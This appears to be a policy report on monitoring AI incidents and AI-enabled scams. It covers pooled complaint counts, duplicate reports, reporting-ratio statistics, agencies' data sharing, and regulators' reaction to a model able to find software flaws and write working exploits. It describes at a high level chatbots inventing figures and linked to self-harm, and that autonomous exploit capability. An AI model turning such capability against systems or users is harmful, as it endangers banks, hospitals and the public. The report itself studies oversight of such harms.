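Self-driving cars provide a real example. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news stories, with the collision reports that companies testing such cars must file in California. In October 2023 the operator Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the number of incidents in the database rose slightly, though the rise was not statistically significant. An analyst using only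 the database would have had no sign that Cruise had stopped running its cars.

### Duplicate reports and inconsistent labels

Pooling also creates duplicates. In the voice-cloning example, Dana's father could complain to four agencies about one call, and a hub that simply added their totals would count it four times.

Duplicates inflate the total and also make it vary more from month to month. Suppose the 400 pooled reports come from only 200 incidents, each reported twice. Every chance increase in incidents counts double, so the standard deviation is about 28 instead of 20. A hub that kept the threshold of 446 would raise a false alarm in about 5% of months instead of 1%. To avoid this, it would have to match reports by details such as phone numbers, account numbers and dates.

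Duplicates and general articles can greatly inflate counts from existing AI databases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD's AI incident monitor for US cases of self-harm linked to chatbots. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to show a trend.

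One reason is that the monitor groups articles about the same event only within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit reported months after a death may appear as a new incident.

If agencies label only half of the relevant reports, the pooled count falls to 200 and the widespread rise falls to 30, which reduces the chance of catching the rise from 74% to about 42%. If the agencies then start to label more carefully, the count rises even though the harm has not. This may have happened with the FBI's count of phishing complaints from older people.

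Even trained people disagree about which incidents belong in a category. Mengesha and colleagues asked people to decide which incidents matched a question about injuries from self-driving cars. The raters' average agreement was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For a question about chatbots and self-harm, it was 0.68. These figures are rough because only three or four people rated each topic. Agencies with different forms and definitions would probably agree less.

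### How drug regulators compare reports

Drug regulators, like an AI incident hub, often lack the usage figures they need to interpret their counts of reported harms. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a veterinary medicine, illustrates this with two painkillers used in people. In 2024, one set of records contained 727 reports of harmful reactions to paracetamol and 10 for meloxicam, but meloxicam may have had fewer users.

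Disproportionality analysis partly avoids this problem. It compares the share of each product's reports that concern a particular harm, rather than the number of reports about each product. The same method could work for AI models if reports named the model involved.

Suppose an AI incident hub has 200 reports about one model, and 30 of them concern invented figures. It also has 2,000 reports about other models, and 60 of those concern invented figures.

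| | Invented figures | All other problems |
|---|---|---|
| The model in question | a = 30 | b = 170 |
| All other models | c = 60 | d = 1,940 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (30 / 200) ÷ (60 / 2,000) = 0.15 ÷ 0.03 = 5

Reports about this model are five times as likely to involve invented figures as reports about the others. The hub can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people use each model, and a news story that increased all kinds of complaint by the same proportion would not change it.

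A high ratio can arise by chance when there are few reports. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of reports to the FDA about cancer drugs, therefore required at least three reports of a reaction. It also calculated a closely related measure, the reporting odds ratio, and required the lower end of its 95% confidence interval to exceed 1. In the AI example, this interval runs from about 3.6 to 9.1, so the result would easily qualify.

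Researchers using the World Health Organization's drug safety database have another safeguard, the information component, which compares the number of reports received with the number expected. The formula in *Molecular basis of mood and cognitive adverse events* first adds half a report to both numbers. If a hub expected 0.01 reports and received one, the simple ratio would be 100. After the adjustment it would be about 3, so a single report would not dominate the list.

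These measures identify products worth investigating, but they do not prove that a product caused the harm. They can also hide a problem. If a billing dispute added 400 unrelated complaints about the model in the example, its PRR would fall from 5 to about 1.7, even if it still invented figures as often as before.

A hub could use this method for faults in AI products as soon as reports named the model. Fraud reports will rarely name one, so for fraud the hub could instead compare periods. For example, it could check whether complaints about callers who sounded like relatives had become a larger share of all scam-call complaints. General news about fraud would then distort the result less, but news about cloned voices still could.

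Calculating a rate is better where usage figures exist. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported crashes of self-driving vehicles in the United States in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints and losses probably rose, but so did the number of attempts, which nobody has counted reliably. Pooling complaints in a hub would still not show whether the scams had become more persuasive or only more common.

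### More reports than anyone can investigate

A hub might also receive more reports than its staff could handle. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated a supervisor that could handle only half of the work arriving each month.

Each month the simulated supervisor received an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. Every report had three values: the resources needed to investigate it, how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem, and the potential damage. A report's priority depended on the product of the last two. Each simulation covered 15 months, with the first three used to set the supervisor's capacity.

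Cebrian and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each of four ways to choose reports. The cost and damage scores have no real-world unit.

| How the supervisor chose reports | Average potential damage of the reports it handled | Average cost per report |
|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 |
| At random | 205 | 8.2 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 |
| Priority balanced across types of risk | 458 | 9.7 |

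When supervisors chose reports by priority, they looked at much more serious ones. But those reports cost more to investigate, so a supervisor that spent its whole budget this way would handle about a quarter fewer than one that took reports in order.

The choice also affected what people reported later. Cebrian and colleagues assumed that people report more when the supervisor acts on their reports and less when it does not. Under that assumption, experts reported more over time and ordinary users reported less. Security problems declined, while problems with content moderation and user experience returned.

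Some of these results follow from the simulation's assumptions. It gave experts' reports higher damage scores, so a policy that favoured serious damage was bound to favour experts. Cebrian and colleagues also applied the method to about 152,000 ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. Choosing by priority again brought the serious cases forward, but the scores came from software that detects toxic language, and no real supervisor took part.

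The simulation suggests a risk for pooling, although it did not test whether a supervisor could notice a rise across many minor reports. The misquoted fee and the false discount in the earlier example would have low priority, and a hub that investigated high-priority reports first might never read them. If it counted only the reports it investigated, it would miss the rise they were part of. The hub should therefore record and count every report before deciding which to investigate.

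Software can help with the reading. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes a system that ranks unusual data points for human reviewers instead of sending an alert whenever a number passes a threshold. A national organisation used it to monitor up to five million data points a day. In a three-month evaluation, reviewers worked 54 times as efficiently as with traditional alerts. An AI incident hub would have far fewer reports, but they would contain more free text and less consistent numbers.

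### Sorting AI incidents into phases

Health agencies often have to act before they have reliable counts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments classified the outbreak into phases and matched their response to the phase. Abraham and colleagues tried to do the same for AI incidents, using six phases:

1. Nobody has recorded an incident.
2. Incidents are rare.
3. Incidents are growing faster than use of the technology, without effective controls.
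4. Incidents are persistently common, without effective controls.
5. Incidents are still common, but controls have reduced their rate and severity.
6. Controls have made incidents rare and mild.

A regulator might only watch for early signs in the second phase but require reports and audits in the fourth. This approach would help agencies that cannot agree on an exact count, if they could identify the phase.

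Abraham and colleagues took their cases from the AI Incident Database. They adjusted the counts for reporting delays and, where they could, for media attention and the amount of use. They then used statistical methods to look for lasting changes in the level of risk, and applied a set of rules to assign a phase based on the level and its direction.

They tested the method on 75 incidents involving self-driving cars from July 2014 to February 2025. For the months since January 2019, they compared the results with California's compulsory collision reports. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The phase in the news-based database therefore gave almost no indication of the phase in the official records.

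The official records were also useful because Abraham and colleagues could separate them by company. The Cruise suspension produced a clear break in Cruise's own collision reports. As with the hypothetical 40 extra reports at one regulator, a change at one company can be obvious in its own records but faint or invisible in a total.

Abraham and colleagues concluded that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics only as evidence. They showed how this might work by reading the incident reports themselves and identifying when Waymo and Cruise had expanded in California. The expansions they identified matched two important changes in the data. But they did not test an independent panel, and the changes they identified were in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was.

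Their other case, 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, had no official record for comparison. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues estimated how available the tools were from the "stars" that users had given to eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A star is like a bookmark and does not show that anyone used the software. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention.

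The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The raw counts did not surge until 2023, so the adjustments seemed to reveal the change about a year earlier. The broad pattern of a low level followed by a lasting higher one held under most of the settings tested.

The timing of the main change was less certain. Different settings put it as early as September 2021 or as late as January 2023, so it is hard to attribute to the release of a particular tool. The measure of use also affected the conclusion about recent risk. The database recorded an average of 13.2 incidents a month between February and September 2025, the most in any period, but the adjusted risk was close to its long-term average because the estimated availability of tools had grown so much.

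Abraham and colleagues also found the March 2022 change in hindsight, using data up to 2025. From October 2021 to the end of 2022, the database recorded fewer than one deepfake incident a month, so an analyst at the time would have had very little to detect.

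## Whether agencies share what they hold

An analyst can add up reports from several agencies only if those agencies share them. Scams are a useful test of whether they would, because US agencies have shared scam complaints for years and auditors have examined the results. The agencies pass on many individual complaints but have not agreed on what to count.

### What auditors found at thirteen agencies

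For its April 2025 audit, GAO asked thirteen agencies which of eleven kinds of anti-scam work they did, from teaching consumers to prosecuting criminals. All of them tried to prevent scams, about half gathered information such as complaints, and most investigated scams or responded in some other way. None knew of a government-wide strategy against scams.

The auditors then checked four existing strategies, from the Treasury, the FBI, the FTC and the White House. Each touched on scams, but none focused on them or specified how the agencies should divide the work. FBI officials acknowledged that agencies had no formal way to coordinate overlapping investigations or share resources.

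CFPB officials told GAO that some agencies informally discussed and exchanged complaints to spot new trends, which is the kind of contact that defenders of sector oversight rely on. More formal efforts moved slowly. A 2022 law required an advisory group on scams against older people, with members from government, consumer groups and several industries, including telecommunications. Its committees met regularly, but the full group had met only twice by the time of the audit.

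### Three agencies that count differently

In 2023 a working group set up by the Federal Reserve defined a scam as "the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain". The CFPB, the FBI and the FTC publish the main federal reports on consumer complaints, but none of them belonged to the group. Agencies across the government have not adopted its definition.

The FBI generally uses "fraud" for transactions the victim did not authorise, and "scam" when a criminal tricks someone into paying or giving up personal information. A thief who uses a stolen card number has therefore committed fraud but not a scam. The FTC treats the two words as synonyms because the harm to the consumer is the same.

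The agencies' forms differ too, and the FBI's complaint form has no field for the type of scam. The FBI used to let victims choose the type of crime, but most chose the wrong one, which could send a complaint to the wrong investigators. Adding a box for AI to every form could lead to similar errors, since victims would probably find that question even harder.

The CFPB's form lists "Fraud or Scam" as an option for only some of the eleven financial products and has no separate field for the amount lost. The bureau can search the written descriptions with a text-analysis model, but the model identifies likely scams only on person-to-person payment platforms.

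At GAO's request, the FTC estimated that in 2023 it received more than 280,000 reports of the kinds of scam that often involve a bank transfer to a criminal, with losses of over $7.8 billion. The FBI's estimate of scam complaints for the same year was about twice as high. GAO warned against adding the agencies' estimates together because their data are incomplete, their methods differ, and some complaints appear in more than one set.

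Most fraud victims never complain to any agency. The Justice Department estimated in 2015 that 15% report the crime to law enforcement, though the share may have changed since today's AI tools appeared. At that rate, a new scam could be hard to notice. If it defrauded 1,000 people in a month and 15% reported it, there would be 150 reports. The eight federal agencies that take scam complaints would receive about 19 each if the reports were spread evenly.

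Complaints appear to leave out much of the suspicious activity that banks report. FinCEN identified about $200 billion of suspicious activity involving impersonation in reports for 2021, including some duplicates. The FTC has estimated that consumer fraud cost as much as $158.3 billion in 2023, after adjusting for unreported cases. Losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre that year were $12.5 billion. These figures cover different things, but differences in definition alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

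### How the agencies answered

GAO made sixteen recommendations. It asked the FBI to lead a government-wide strategy and asked all three agencies to improve their data in four ways and measure whether their consumer education works. The table gives the FBI's and FTC's positions on the four data recommendations, including the updates they sent in late 2025.

| Recommendation | FBI | FTC |
|---|---|---|
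| Make data collection more consistent | Agreed, and said it would explore a shared classification of scam types | Called this difficult, but will review how it matches other agencies' categories to its own |
| Publish an estimate of its own scam complaints and losses | Agreed, and will explore ways to do it | Will review the categories in its database |
| Produce one government-wide estimate that includes unreported scams | Disagreed, and said agencies such as the FTC were better placed | Said it already publishes estimates of fraud losses |
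| Agree on a definition of scams | Disagreed, and said it could not compel other agencies to adopt one | Said the Federal Reserve's definition did not fit its legal duties |

The CFPB did not comment on the audit. In October 2025 it said it would watch what the FBI and the FTC did before deciding whether to act. The FBI thought an agency like the FTC should lead the work on the estimate, and the FTC thought its existing figures partly provided one. In its March 2026 testimony, GAO said none of the three had specified whether its planned actions were under way or when they might begin.

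The FBI was more positive about a strategy and agreed to lead one. In October 2025 it described plans for a working group and a centre where law enforcement and regulators could share information. It also said it would need new laws and more money.

Some of the agencies' objections are reasonable. The FTC enforces a law against deceptive practices that covers far more than scams, so it can't simply replace its categories with a banking definition. The FBI would rather have its staff pursue criminals than compile statistics. Analysts could notice a new kind of fraud without a perfect estimate of the national total. Each agency could keep its own labels and publish a table showing how they correspond to the other agencies' labels. If the labels stayed the same from year to year, analysts could still see a rise in fraud.

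### What Consumer Sentinel pools

The best evidence that agencies can share information is the Consumer Sentinel Network, the FTC's database of complaints about fraud and other consumer problems. GAO counted 46 contributors, including federal and state agencies, companies and nonprofits. In 2024 the network received 2.6 million fraud complaints, with reported losses of more than $12.5 billion.

Of the 46 organisations that contribute, three supplied more than 75% of the fraud complaints in 2024: the FTC itself, the Better Business Bureau and the FBI. The CFPB sent the most complaints overall, but only 1% of the fraud complaints. Five of the eight federal agencies that take scam complaints from consumers do not contribute.

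Law enforcement staff can search the database if their organisation signs a confidentiality and data security agreement. They can use it to find witnesses, link complaints about the same operation and see how victims paid. A regulator with its own investigators might qualify, but a medical device reviewer or an AI developer would not normally have access, and the public can see only summaries.

Sentinel has revealed new kinds of fraud. In December 2024 the FTC described job scams in which people complete simple online tasks, such as "liking" videos, and then have to deposit money to collect their supposed earnings. It had received no reports of these scams in 2020, about 5,000 in 2023 and about 20,000 in the first half of 2024. The FTC could detect the scams from these reports but could not identify the software that the criminals used, because the reports described only what the victims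 saw.

Contributors do not all ask for the same details. Some have no separate field for the loss, so Sentinel's total for losses is probably too low. The FTC assigns other agencies' complaints to its own categories where it can, and has begun to use machine learning to check the categories against the descriptions. It could use the same method to find complaints about callers who sounded like relatives, even if the victims never mentioned AI. But GAO reported that neither the FTC nor its contributors had seen a need to require the same fields from everyone, partly because of the cost.

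A larger gap is that the FBI does not send Sentinel complaints filed on behalf of a business if they include the business's name. In the $129 million executive-impersonation case, the listed victims were hospitals, a bank and other companies. If they complained to the FBI in their own names, an investigator searching Sentinel would not have found those complaints.

The FBI told GAO that passing on business complaints could damage trust in the bureau. It also said that it shares some findings with other government agencies, but not information about the victims of cyberattacks. The concern about trust is reasonable, because companies might stop reporting if they thought their complaints would reach a regulator that could fine them. But the FBI could remove the company's name and still pass on its industry, the date, the method and the amount lost.

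### What the law lets agencies pass on

Several laws restrict what agencies can share, but they allow more sharing than agencies' habits might suggest. They mostly protect the identities of people and companies, or the confidentiality between a bank and its supervisor. The table describes US law, except for the last row.

| Limit | What it restricts | What agencies or firms may still pass on |
|---|---|---|
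| Secrecy of suspicious activity reports | Disclosure of a report, or of the fact that one exists | FinCEN can share reports with law enforcement and financial regulators for official purposes, and can publish trends. Banks can share the underlying facts if this does not reveal a report. |
| Bank supervisory privilege | Disclosure of examiners' findings and their exchanges with a bank | Bank supervisors can share with each other, and can give other agencies access on conditions. A bank's ordinary business records are not covered. |
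| Health privacy | Disclosure of identifiable patient information by healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | Providers can report problems with medical products to the FDA, and can give information to public health and oversight agencies. They can share data that no longer identify patients. |
| EU data protection law | Use or transfer of personal data without a legal basis | Authorities can share anonymous counts and descriptions of methods, and can share personal data where a law provides a basis. |

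US banks can also warn one another about customers they suspect of money laundering, and the law protects them from lawsuits if they follow certain steps. Phone companies and AI developers cannot join this arrangement because it covers only financial institutions. A bank that suspects a caller of using a cloned voice can therefore warn another bank more easily than it can warn the phone company that carried the call.

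Supervisory privilege protects what bank examiners learn from internal documents and from discussing weaknesses with managers, who might be less candid if their words could reach a competitor or a court. If an examiner found that a bank's chat service was inventing fees, the supervisor could tell other bank supervisors, but it would need to follow its own disclosure rules before giving the examination report to the FDA. It could more easily issue a general warning that didn't name the bank.

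Health privacy law can keep exact dates from analysts who need them. The standard method of removing identifiers from patient records leaves only the year of any date connected with the patient's care. In the example of the model that began to invent figures after an update on 3 March, records shared in this form could not show whether the wrong dose came before or after the update. The law allows a fuller set of data, with exact dates, for research, public health and certain other purposes if the recipient signs an agreement. A direct report to the FDA can also include the date.

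Data protection laws also limit what agencies can share from their own databases. The US Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops a federal agency from disclosing records about a person without consent, but has exceptions for law enforcement requests and for "routine uses" that the agency has announced in advance. The CFPB or the FCC could announce such a use for a central database, as long as it was compatible with the reason for collecting the records. In the EU, staff of data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy, which covers confidential details in breach notices but not general statistics.

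None of these laws would normally stop one regulator from telling another that it received 60 reports of invented figures in April, or that most of them involved one version of a product. The exception is a count so small that someone could recognise the person or company behind it.

The laws make it harder to remove duplicate complaints. A hub could discover that Dana's father complained to four agencies about one call only if it had his name, his phone number or the account that received the money. Agencies could reduce this problem by using the same secret formula to turn each phone number into a code. The hub could then match complaints about the same number without seeing the number itself. The codes might still count as personal data under EU law, and anyone who obtained the formula could work out the numbers. The agencies would still need an agreement, but it would cover much less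 sensitive material than the complaints themselves.

### What Executive Order 14390 has produced

Nineteen days before the March 2026 testimony, President Trump signed an order on cybercrime and fraud. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026), gave five departments until 5 May to review their powers and methods, and until 4 July to send the president a plan against the foreign criminal groups behind scam centres and cybercrime. It gave the attorney general until 4 June to recommend a programme to compensate victims with money recovered from criminals.

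The plan had to create a team to coordinate federal work, and it had to include ways to improve information sharing across the government. The order did not require anyone to publish the plan. It gave the work to the departments of State, the Treasury, War, Justice and Homeland Security, and did not mention the FTC, the CFPB or the FCC. It also did not direct agencies to adopt a common definition or produce a national estimate, so it did only part of what the auditors had wanted.

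The White House followed the order with a memorandum on 12 August. *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026) explains that the memorandum lets approved companies spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups' computer systems under federal direction. Officials had 60 days to write the procedures. Participating companies can obtain threat information from other firms and use it to propose operations, and they must tell the government's coordination centre if they discover an imminent attack on critical infrastructure. The purpose of this sharing is to disrupt criminals, and the memorandum's main text does not set up a way to compare complaints across sectors.

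In November, FinCEN brought together banks, digital asset firms and law enforcement to share information about scam centres' finances, according to a notice on Newsroom America. Later that month, the departments of Justice and Homeland Security announced the Threat Disruption Center, the closest thing to a shared reporting system that the order has produced. *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime* (Greig, 2026) reports that the centre will sort victims' complaints, map criminal networks and exchange information with companies in near real time. A company could then pause a victim's payment, take down a website or ban an account while investigators built a case.

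The centre is part of a permanent task force that links over 30 federal agencies with more than 440 state and local bodies. Claims Journal's *Trump Administration Unveils Project to Combat Cybercrime* (2026) reports that the government is paying TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, about $95 million for technical support that includes an AI platform. TRM's chief executive said the company was looking at how AI could sort complaints quickly enough for the government to return money to victims.

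TRM said the centre had moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites, identified 101 new fraud networks for investigation, and added more than 6,600 cryptocurrency addresses to a screening network. These early figures come from the contractor, and they measure activity rather than any fall in losses.

The Justice Department (2026) published broader results on 24 November. Since the order, its prosecutors had acted in more than 400 cases against over 800 defendants. Those actions include verdicts and sentences as well as new charges, so many of the cases probably began before March. The FBI's director said the bureau had directly warned more than 11,000 people about scam attempts and prevented over $690 million in potential losses. The warnings are better evidence of information sharing than the prosecutions, because an FBI official told Greig that members of the new centre had worked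 together to warn victims before they lost money.

The Threat Disruption Center could find links between cases that separate agencies would miss. If a hospital in Missouri and a pet food company in Florida sent money to accounts controlled by the same group, the centre's analysts might discover this from the payments. They would then know who received the money, but not necessarily which tool had faked the executives' voices. Greig says the centre will watch services that criminals use, listing social media, web hosting, internet domains, cryptocurrency and banking, but does not mention AI developers. A developer that joined the centre could check whether accounts linked to a known fraud network had used its model.

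The centre is also of little use for harm that involves no crime. Its main targets are foreign groups, and it has no reason to receive reports of a wrong dose or a misquoted fee. The proposed AI incident hubs would cover such failures.

### Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre

Australia took a more centralized approach, opening the National Anti-Scam Centre within its competition and consumer regulator in July 2023. The centre gives people one place to report scams and shares data with government agencies, police, banks, phone companies and consumer groups. It also coordinates efforts to stop scams, such as taking down scam websites.

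The Australian government reported that scam losses fell by 13.1% from 2022 to 2023. GAO attributes such reductions to countries' strategies, but the centre opened halfway through 2023, so it cannot explain any fall in the first six months. The fall steepened later in the year, and losses in the last quarter were 43% lower than a year earlier. This is what one would expect if the centre helped, but there could be other causes.

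| Year | Reported losses in Australia | Change from the year before | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A$3.1 billion | | About 507,000 |
| 2023 | A$2.7 billion | Down 13.1% | About 602,000 |
| 2024 | A$2.0 billion | Down 25.9% | About 495,000 |

The figures combine reports to the government with reports from banks and others. Less reporting probably doesn't explain the fall in losses in 2023, because the number of reports rose by almost a fifth. In 2024 both losses and reports fell, so less reporting could explain some of that year's change.

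The improvement may not have lasted. Scamwatch, the centre's reporting service, received reports of about A$119 million in losses in the first four months of 2025, over a quarter more than in the same months of 2024. Scamwatch receives only some of the reports behind the annual totals, and a few large investment scams can change its figures considerably.

Australia had several other measures against scams at about the same time. In 2023 the largest banks began to delay or block some payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which scammers often use. Phone companies were already blocking scam calls and texts under earlier rules, and the financial markets regulator started a programme to remove fraudulent investment websites. The centre worked with many of these organisations, so its contribution might be hard to separate from theirs, even in a detailed study.

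Australia's losses fell in 2023 and 2024, while internet crime losses reported to the FBI grew from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $20.9 billion in 2025, so Australia's fall was not simply part of a trend that every country shared. Something in Australia probably helped, but the comparison can't show whether it was the centre, the banks or the phone companies.

Britain's experience is a reason for caution, because its fraud strategy would have looked like a success if auditors had looked only at data up to March 2024. Britain published the strategy in May 2023, and GAO reports that fraud was 13% lower in June 2023 than a year earlier. The strategy could hardly have caused that drop in a month. Fraud was still falling in March 2024, but by September 2024 it was 19% higher than a year before.

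The Australian centre's main advantage for noticing AI risks is that banks, phone companies and online platforms send information to the same place. Under a law Australia passed in February 2025, these industries must prevent, detect and report scams once the government designates them. A sudden rise in cloned voices could then appear in reports from both banks and phone companies, and one body would be responsible for looking at both. The centre would still need a developer or a forensic laboratory to identify the model that produced the voices.

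### Coordination in Britain and the European Union

Britain's competition, communications and data protection regulators formed a standing group, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. The forum studies new technologies and tries to keep its members' rules consistent. In 2024 it began a pilot service for companies whose questions about AI and other digital products fell under more than one regulator.

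The forum makes it easier for a communications official to ask a financial official about cloned voices. But participation is voluntary, and the forum is not a channel for incident reports. Each member must still follow its own laws on disclosure. The medicines regulator is not a member, so the forum's members would not automatically connect an invented dose with an invented bank fee.

The European Union has focused on how companies file reports. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, to be run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company could submit one report, and the system would send it to each authority entitled to receive it. The proposal covers incidents under laws on cybersecurity, personal data, financial firms' technology, digital identity and critical infrastructure.

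A hospital supplier whose AI tool leaked patient records could then report the leak to a data protection authority and a cybersecurity authority at the same time. Both would start with the same facts, which would make it easier to recognise a shared incident. They would still need someone to compare that report with reports from other companies.

The AI Act amendment of July 2026 came from a separate proposal in the same package, and it did not create the entry point. The Commission's initial list of covered laws also left out the AI Act, so companies would still report serious AI incidents through other channels.

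## Whether regulators learn of new capabilities before harm occurs

A single entry point, like a complaint database, receives reports only after something has gone wrong. In April 2026, however, US financial regulators learned of a new AI capability before any known attack on a bank had used it. Anthropic had discovered in its own tests that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and phone companies all run, and it told the government.

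### What Anthropic found and whom it told

Anthropic had not trained its Mythos model specifically to hack, and described the ability as a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). In one test, engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for flaws overnight. By morning it had found them and written a complete, working attack.

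Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in an operating system designed for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Another had gone undetected through five million automated tests.

An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic publication, that this step worried them most. Mythos could write the parts of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack.

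Developers have commercial reasons to exaggerate what their models can do, so outside tests matter. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model averaged 16 steps and never finished.

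The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos was a major advance in writing exploits. The capability jump seems to have been real, at least against weak defences.

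The public first heard of the model about two weeks before its launch, when a mistake in Anthropic's publishing system exposed a draft blog post that warned of serious new risks to cybersecurity.

Anthropic told Platformer that it briefed senior US officials before the launch, including some at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests new models. Platformer, whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic, reported that it was unclear whether the government had accepted the company's offer to help it evaluate Mythos. Anthropic and the government were in court at the time over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

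California's reporting law would not have required these briefings, because no incident had occurred.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos but did not release it to the public. It gave roughly 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software. By then, software makers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found.

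### A private meeting with five bank chiefs

On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting, which officials had arranged at short notice while many of the executives were already in Washington. Officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. JPMorgan's chief executive could not attend, but the bank already had access to Mythos as a Glasswing partner.

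Some people familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed that officials feared for the whole financial system, and that the meeting was not part of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

The bank chiefs did not learn of the model much earlier than anyone who read Anthropic's website that day. The summons probably did more to get their attention than to inform them. It is unclear how Bessent and Powell learned of the model. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*, a Reuters report, quotes a source who said that Anthropic had briefed senior officials and industry figures in advance, but it does not name the officials.

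Neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve published an account of the meeting. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a Notice & Comment commentary by the law student Ovais Rehman Shah, describes the meeting as having left no written record at all. Outsiders can't confirm that, since officials may have kept private notes.

Shah's concern is mostly legal. If hackers later robbed one of these banks, shareholders might argue that its directors had ignored a clear warning, and the FTC might call its security unreasonable. Neither side could easily prove what the bank's chief executive had heard. Shah wants regulators to set out when they will call such meetings and who must attend, and to give every participant a written summary to pass to its board. Large energy and healthcare organisations would have to attend, as well as banks.

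Officials may prefer not to keep records because courts can demand them and a written warning can limit what a regulator does later. Shah would address the first concern by keeping the summary confidential under bank supervisory privilege. Regulators would then probably need a separate version for the FDA or the FCC that leaves out details of particular banks.

### What other financial regulators did

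The warning spread quickly among financial regulators. The table combines events from Bloomberg, the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), and *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026), an article for risk managers.

| Date in 2026 | Body | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Met the heads of five large banks in private |
| 10 April | Bank of Canada | Met the country's major banks and financial firms |
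| Mid-April | Bank of England | Its governor, Andrew Bailey, publicly raised the danger that Mythos posed to cybersecurity |
| 1 May | Federal Reserve | Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, discussed Mythos in a speech |
| 15 May | Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and British finance ministry | Published a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber resilience |

Unlike the Washington meeting, the British statement gave firms public written advice. It appeared 38 days after Anthropic's announcement and did not name Mythos or Anthropic. In the text on the FCA website, the authorities judge that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could do in cyberattacks, and do it faster and more cheaply. They advise financial firms to make sure their boards understand the risk, to fix flaws faster and in larger numbers, to check software from suppliers, and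 to prepare to recover quickly from an attack.

The statement ends with a note that it reinforces existing messages and does not introduce new expectations. This fits the argument that sector regulators can respond to a new tool with rules they already have. Most of the advice would suit a hospital or a power company just as well, but the authorities addressed it to the firms they regulate. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes more general guidance.

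A bank could know about the capability without being able to test its own systems with it. Bowman said banks of all sizes were worried about access to Mythos, and Bailey said at the end of May that British banks had not yet arranged access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, offered access to about 150 more organisations. The company's first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

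### Health, energy and communications

Hospitals, power companies and phone networks use the same operating systems and browsers as banks. But Bloomberg, Reuters, Platformer and Shah do not name any health, energy or communications regulator that received a briefing in April, or give a date for a later one. Shah wrote that banking "received the first warning" and expected energy, healthcare and transport to face the same issue in time.

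Other regulators may have received private warnings. The meeting with the banks became public only because people talked to reporters, and CISA works with operators of critical infrastructure in many sectors. Still, there is no public evidence that a medical or communications regulator heard about Mythos from the government before the model was in the news.

Banks may have come first partly because they were easy to reach. Two officials could gather most of the largest US lenders in one room, but the country has thousands of hospitals, and no single official supervises them all.

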